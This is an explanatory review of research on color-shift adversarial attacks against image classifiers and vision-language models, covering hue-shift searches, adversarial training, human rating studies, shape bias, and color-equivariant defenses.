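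A network can classify most shifted versions of a picture correctly and still score near zero, because the search tries many shifts and only one has to fool it. Suppose that one shift in a hundred fools the network on a particular picture. The chance that 1,000 independent tries all miss is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so this picture would almost certainly count as a failure. The calculation is only approximate because the search's ranges change as it goes on.

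The pictures also differ in how easily a color shift changes the classifier's label. If every try had the same 14 percent chance of changing any picture's label, only 1 percent of the pictures would keep their label after about 30 tries. But more than 5 percent kept it after 1,000 tries, so for some pictures hardly any color shift changes the label.

The worst case matters for security, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The accuracy after a single shift is a better measure of how the network copes with unfamiliar colors in general. By that measure, negatives seem to be harder than shifted hues, since the small VGG networks of 2017 labeled fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 negatives correctly. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but it suggests that much of the color attack's strength comes from the search, which the paper's claim to reduce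 accuracy "by about 90%" leaves out.

### Why training against small perturbations did not help

The result for the second network raises the question of what its training covered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in 𝒮 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

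Here θ is the network's weights, y is the true label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For each training picture, the inner step looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed picture.

For CIFAR-10, 𝒮 contained every change of at most 8 units per color component on a scale of 0 to 255. The network was still 45.8 percent accurate against their strongest attack within this limit, a very good result at the time. A color shift usually falls far outside 𝒮. For example, turning the red pixel into (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) raises its green component by 0.6, or 153 units, about 19 times the limit.

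Mądry and colleagues promised robustness only within 𝒮 and named broader measures of visual similarity as a direction for future research, so the 8.4 percent score does not contradict their claims. It does show that the network's resistance to tiny changes did not extend to all changes that people can ignore. Hosseini and Poovendran also ran this test to check that their shifts did not fool networks merely by adding something like noise.

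Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, later found the same weakness by following the gradient of the loss instead of drawing shifts at random. On ImageNet, their hue attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1 to 50.9 percent, and that of one trained against small perturbations from 62.4 to 38.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, they combined changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. In this experiment, at least, training against small perturbations made the network more vulnerable to these changes, leaving it with 21.3 percent accuracy, compared with 44.2 percent for the ordinary network.

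One defense against color shifts that Hosseini and Poovendran did not try is to give the classifier only the value (V) of each pixel. The search never changes V, so the classifier would receive the same input and assign the same label after any shift. Converting pictures to gray by luminance would not give the same guarantee, because the shifts do change luminance. A value-only classifier would lose whatever useful information color provides, and it would have no special protection against negatives.

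### Training on shifted colors

Hosseini and Poovendran tried the more obvious defense of training a VGG16 on regular images together with randomly shifted ones. In each pass through the data, they drew δH from 0 to 1 and δS from −1 to 1. The network kept 69.1 percent accuracy after the full search, compared with 5.7 percent for the pretrained VGG16. On regular images it scored 3.7 points lower, perhaps because it could rely less on color where color was a helpful clue.

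The gap between 89.9 and 69.1 percent shows that the defense was incomplete even against the kind of change used in training. Random training covers typical shifts, while the attack searches for exceptions. Hsiung and colleagues trained on the worst shifts they could find, along with harmful changes in brightness, contrast and rotation, and small pixel perturbations. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was 66.6 percent accurate against the combined attack, compared with 44.2 percent for the ordinary network. On regular images, it was 82.1 percent accurate, compared with 95.2 percent for the ordinary network.

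Hosseini and Poovendran warned that a network improved by this training may not have learned "higher level semantic features" and is likely to remain vulnerable to other kinds of semantic adversarial examples. They took this caution from Jo and Bengio, who had altered pictures with two filters. One removed fine detail, and the other removed a random selection of the wave patterns that make up an image. A 200-layer network trained on regular CIFAR-10 pictures mislabeled 5.2 percent of regular test pictures but 23.4 percent of those without fine detail. When Jo and Bengio trained it on regular pictures and both filtered kinds, it mislabeled at most 7.3 percent of any kind.

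Jo and Bengio thought that this network had probably gained only "a superficial robustness" to the filters. This was a conjecture, since they did not test it on a new kind of alteration, but another of their results supports it. A network trained only on the randomly filtered pictures mislabeled 34.2 percent of the pictures without fine detail, more than the network trained on regular pictures did. The CIFAR-10 network that Le and Kayal trained on color shifts is more direct evidence for the warning, since it handled new color shifts well but still did badly on negatives.

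## How later research used, tested and corrected the work

With a uniform color shift, the attacker can vary only two numbers, and the same shift applies to the whole picture. A shift that gives a wall a plausible new color may also turn the face in front of it green. Later attackers still allowed color changes of any size but chose them region by region.

### From one shift to many

ColorFool, which Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro published in 2020, recolors areas that look natural in many colors, such as a background wall. cAdv, which Bhattad and colleagues introduced the same year, divides the picture into segments and feeds color hints to a network that adds color to pictures, so that the recolored segments fool the classifier. Natural Color Fool (2022), by Yuan and colleagues, gives each segment colors from a realistic range taken from a large collection of labeled scenes.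 These descriptions come from *SCOOTER*, the framework for judging such images.

Other researchers applied the term "semantic" to changes other than global color shifts. Joshi and colleagues, in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), altered attributes of faces, and *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering* (2019) altered a three-dimensional scene before rendering it as an image. The word's meaning changed slightly, from Hosseini and Poovendran's sense that the object stays the same to the sense that the attacker changes something people have a name for, such as hair color.

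### Raters were not fooled

The *SCOOTER* team ran the human test that Hosseini and Poovendran had left out, using ImageNet photographs. They invited 128 people online and kept the ratings of 74, excluding those who dropped out or failed checks of color vision, comprehension or attention. Each of the 74 rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 color-shifted ones, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

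The color-shifted pictures averaged −1.063 and the untouched ones 0.921. The team counted an attack as imperceptible only if the two averages were within 0.2 of each other, a margin they based on how much the average for untouched photographs varied between random groups of raters. The gap here was about ten times that. They put five newer attacks through the same test with other raters, and none of them passed either:

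| Attack | Fooled the network | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform color shift (2018) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The last three attacks use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The simple color shift from 2018 got a better rating than four of the five, including both color attacks designed to look more natural. ACA had a slightly smaller gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures, because its raters were also less sure about the real ones.

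This result favors the old method less than it seems to, because raters saw only the pictures on which an attack had succeeded, about 420 for the uniform shift and over 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. An attack that succeeds only on easy pictures may not have to change them much. The two attacks with the lowest success rates have the two best ratings, and apart from cAdv, the ratings get steadily worse as the success rate rises. *SCOOTER* also describes the successful color-shifted pictures as subtly greyish. Faded colors are easier to accept in a photograph than the strong red that Natural Color Fool sometimes adds.

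### Looking modified and being unrecognizable

The study is good evidence that color-shifted pictures do not look natural, but not that people fail to recognize what is in them. Raters were told to mark pictures with "unusual or unnatural coloring", such as grayscale pictures, as modified, so someone who immediately recognized a purple horse as a horse should still have answered "definitely modified".

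*SCOOTER* proposes its own definition with three conditions. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, the classifier must get it wrong, and people must not rate it as noticeably more modified than real pictures. Hosseini and Poovendran's definition contains only the first two. The ratings test only the third, so the first, which Hosseini and Poovendran wrote as Ω(x\*) = Ω(x), remains untested for color shifts. A fairly inexpensive study could settle it by showing people the shifted pictures and asking them to name the object.

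The third condition can matter a great deal to an attacker, however, because strange colors may give the attack away if a person reviews the pictures. A model can do some of this reviewing too. The same team gave the rating task to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, which rated 89 percent of the color-shifted pictures as modified and 96 percent of the untouched ones as real.

### Why the search rarely worked on ImageNet

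The 14.2 percent success rate looks very low next to the results on CIFAR-10, where the search reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 8.4 percent. *SCOOTER* also allowed 1,000 tries per picture, so the number of tries does not explain the difference. Its target, a ResNet-50, was also trained to resist small perturbations.

The choice of pictures probably explains much of it. The team first removed pictures that showed several of ImageNet's objects or none. For each class, they then kept the pictures that the network labeled correctly with the highest confidence, and removed any that already looked edited. This makes sense for a study of appearance, because it leaves out pictures that are easy to attack. But the resulting success rate is a poor estimate for ordinary photographs, and the CIFAR-10 figure even includes pictures that the network got wrong before the attack.

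A more recent experiment supports this explanation. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hue of ImageNet's validation pictures without searching for harmful angles. Their adversarially trained network, a smaller ResNet-34, classified 66.0 percent of the original pictures correctly and averaged 50.6 percent over ten hue rotations, a loss of almost a quarter of its correct answers. It would lose more under a search of 1,000 tries on the same pictures. The two networks differ in size and training, so the comparison is rough, but 14.2 percent is clearly not a general measure of how well such networks resist color shifts.

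*SCOOTER* also tests whether shifts found on one network fool another, which the 2018 paper did not do. Of the pictures that fooled the target, 92 percent fooled none of four other networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 labeled 95.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 98.9 percent of the original photographs. An attacker who can query the target has an advantage over one who must practice on a substitute and then make a single attempt, which will usually fail.

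### Does a preference for shape help?

Hosseini and colleagues had expected a network that classifies by shape to cope with changed colors, but they doubted that CNNs classify by shape unless trained to. Geirhos and colleagues' finding that ImageNet networks favor texture seemed to support that doubt. It suggests an obvious remedy, training networks to prefer shape so that they also resist color changes.

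Kihara and colleagues compared several ways of training a ResNet-34, and their results cast doubt on this remedy. They trained one network on ordinary ImageNet pictures together with Stylized-ImageNet, a set that Geirhos and colleagues made by repainting the pictures in other styles so that texture no longer reveals the class. They trained two others to match both the correct labels and the class probabilities produced by a "teacher" network. One teacher had been trained on edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from pictures, and the other on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness.

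| Training of the ResNet-34 | Regular | Average over hue rotations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 73.9% | 61.8% | 12.1 points |
| Plus repainted pictures | 72.2% | 62.3% | 9.9 points |
| With an edge-map teacher | 71.1% | 66.1% | 5.0 points |
| With an event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 4.3 points |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 50.6% | 15.4 points |

Training on the repainted pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues designed to teach shape, raised accuracy on hue-rotated pictures by only half a point. The network that learned from edge maps gained 4.3 points, although its preference for shape barely changed. It classified pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture by shape 27 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary network. The event-camera student did so 38 percent of the time but was slightly less accurate than the edge-map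 student on hue-rotated pictures.

So a preference for shape over texture and a tolerance for wrong colors are partly separate. The two teachers that helped had both learned from material without color, which may matter more than shape. But the absence of color cannot be the whole explanation, because the student of a third teacher did worse on rotated hues than the ordinary network. That teacher had learned from the differences between two altered gray versions of the same picture, an imitation of event-camera data.

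The ordinary network scored 62.4 percent on grayscale pictures, almost the same as its average on pictures with rotated hues, so wrong colors did about as much harm on average as no color. But accuracy fell sharply at certain angles of rotation, and an attacker would look for those angles.

The last row of the table is consistent with the 2018 finding that training against small perturbations does not protect against color shifts. Such training may also make a network more vulnerable to these shifts, though by less than the raw difference in scores. The adversarially trained network scored 11.2 points lower than the ordinary one on pictures with rotated hues, but it already scored 7.9 points lower on regular pictures.

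### Networks built for hue shifts

One way to improve on the random color shifts of 2018 is to train on harmful combinations of color, brightness and rotation, as Hsiung and colleagues did. Another is to make the network itself color-equivariant, so that shifting a picture's hue changes the network's internal features in a predictable way. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette build such a network in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) by transforming the input picture before applying the filters.

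In a simple version, the network makes three copies of each picture, with hue shifts of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and applies the same filters to all three. If an attacker has shifted the picture by 1/3, the copies have total shifts of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A shift of 1 is the same as a shift of 0, so the network gets the same three pictures in a different order. If a late layer takes the largest response across the copies, the order makes no difference and the label cannot change.

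In this version, the guarantee covers only shifts that are multiples of 1/3, and nearly all the random shifts in Hosseini and Poovendran's search would fall between those multiples. More copies narrow the gaps but take more computing. The three copies also would not protect the network against negatives, because a negative changes each pixel's value as well as its hue.

Any remedy that makes a network ignore color will cause trouble when color is part of the task. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) gives the example of a robot that had to pick up either a red or a pink object. Simple data augmentation, meant to help the robot cope with changes in lighting, lowered its success rate under normal light from 65 to 50 percent. In three quarters of the failures, the robot grasped the object of the wrong color. With 40 trials, the drop is only six extra failures, so its size is uncertain, but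 confusing the colors is the kind of mistake one would expect. A robot can still resist some color changes without losing the ability to tell colors apart. With a more careful method, ChromaGuard, the robot succeeded in 82.5 percent of trials under normal light and 72.5 percent under lighting designed to mislead it, compared with 20 percent for the unprotected version under the misleading light.

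### Vision-language models

The models in the experiments so far choose from a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models instead take a picture and a written question, and answer in words. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COLORBENCH*, tested 32 of these models on questions about color and on whether they could ignore color.

For the second purpose, they took 493 pictures with multiple-choice questions whose answers do not depend on color. They recolored each picture in up to nine ways, shifting the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in one of three areas: the whole picture, the part the question is about, or the largest part unrelated to the question. People then removed versions that looked unnatural or had hardly changed. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and every recolored version.

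Scores ranged from 38.7 percent for LLaVA-OV-0.5B to 86.2 percent for InternVL2.5-78B. Larger models generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score, but InternVL2-76B scored 68.6 percent, ten points below a model about half its size from the same family. Google's Gemini 2 Flash scored 70.7 percent and GPT-4o only 46.2 percent, less than several models with two or three billion parameters. Yet GPT-4o was among the best at answering questions about color, so recognizing colors and ignoring them appear to be different skills.

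Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's score to 69.9 percent and Gemini's to 73.6. Liang and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model more confident in the right answer. Another possibility is that reasoning only makes its answers more consistent. A model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes fail one of ten questions even if the ten pictures are identical. Testing the models on ten unaltered copies of each picture would have been a useful control.

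This test is much milder than an adversarial search. Every model gets the same recolored versions, whereas the 2018 search looks for a shift that fools the particular network. The benchmark also leaves saturation unchanged and excludes the strangest results. It is still stricter than average accuracy, because a model gets no credit for a picture if it gets even one of the ten versions wrong. GPT-4o's score of 46.2 percent could mean an average accuracy anywhere from 46.2 percent, if it got every version of the failed pictures wrong, to 94.6 percent, if it got only one version of each wrong.

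Low scores also need careful interpretation because a model that ignored the picture and always chose the same option would be perfectly consistent, and would get credit whenever that option was right. Some of the smallest model's 38.7 percent could come from this. Liang and colleagues tested people on most of the benchmark's other tasks but give no human score for this one.

The benchmark's models date from early 2025 or earlier, and no comparable test of the leading 2026 models on negatives or shifted hues seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence comes from *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), in which Jung, Jeong and colleagues made pictures from physics questions slightly lighter or darker, with up to 15 random variations each. This changes value but leaves hue and saturation roughly the same, except in pixels that reach the limit of the scale. Hosseini and Poovendran did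 the reverse, changing hue and saturation while keeping value the same.

At least one of the variations changed the answer on 9.6 percent of questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Among smaller open models, the rate was 47.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4 percent for Gemma-3-12B. These figures count any changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Jung and colleagues switched off random variation in the models' answers only where they could, so some of the changes in the commercial models may be due to chance.

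They also tried a mild color change on the two open models, shifting the white balance to make the whole picture warmer or cooler. This changed Qwen's answer on 44.3 percent of questions and Gemma's on 60.6 percent. Compressing the pictures twice as JPEG files, which hardly affects their colors, had about the same effect, changing 43.6 and 66.4 percent of answers respectively. The two models therefore seem to be unstable under small changes in general, rather than especially sensitive to color.
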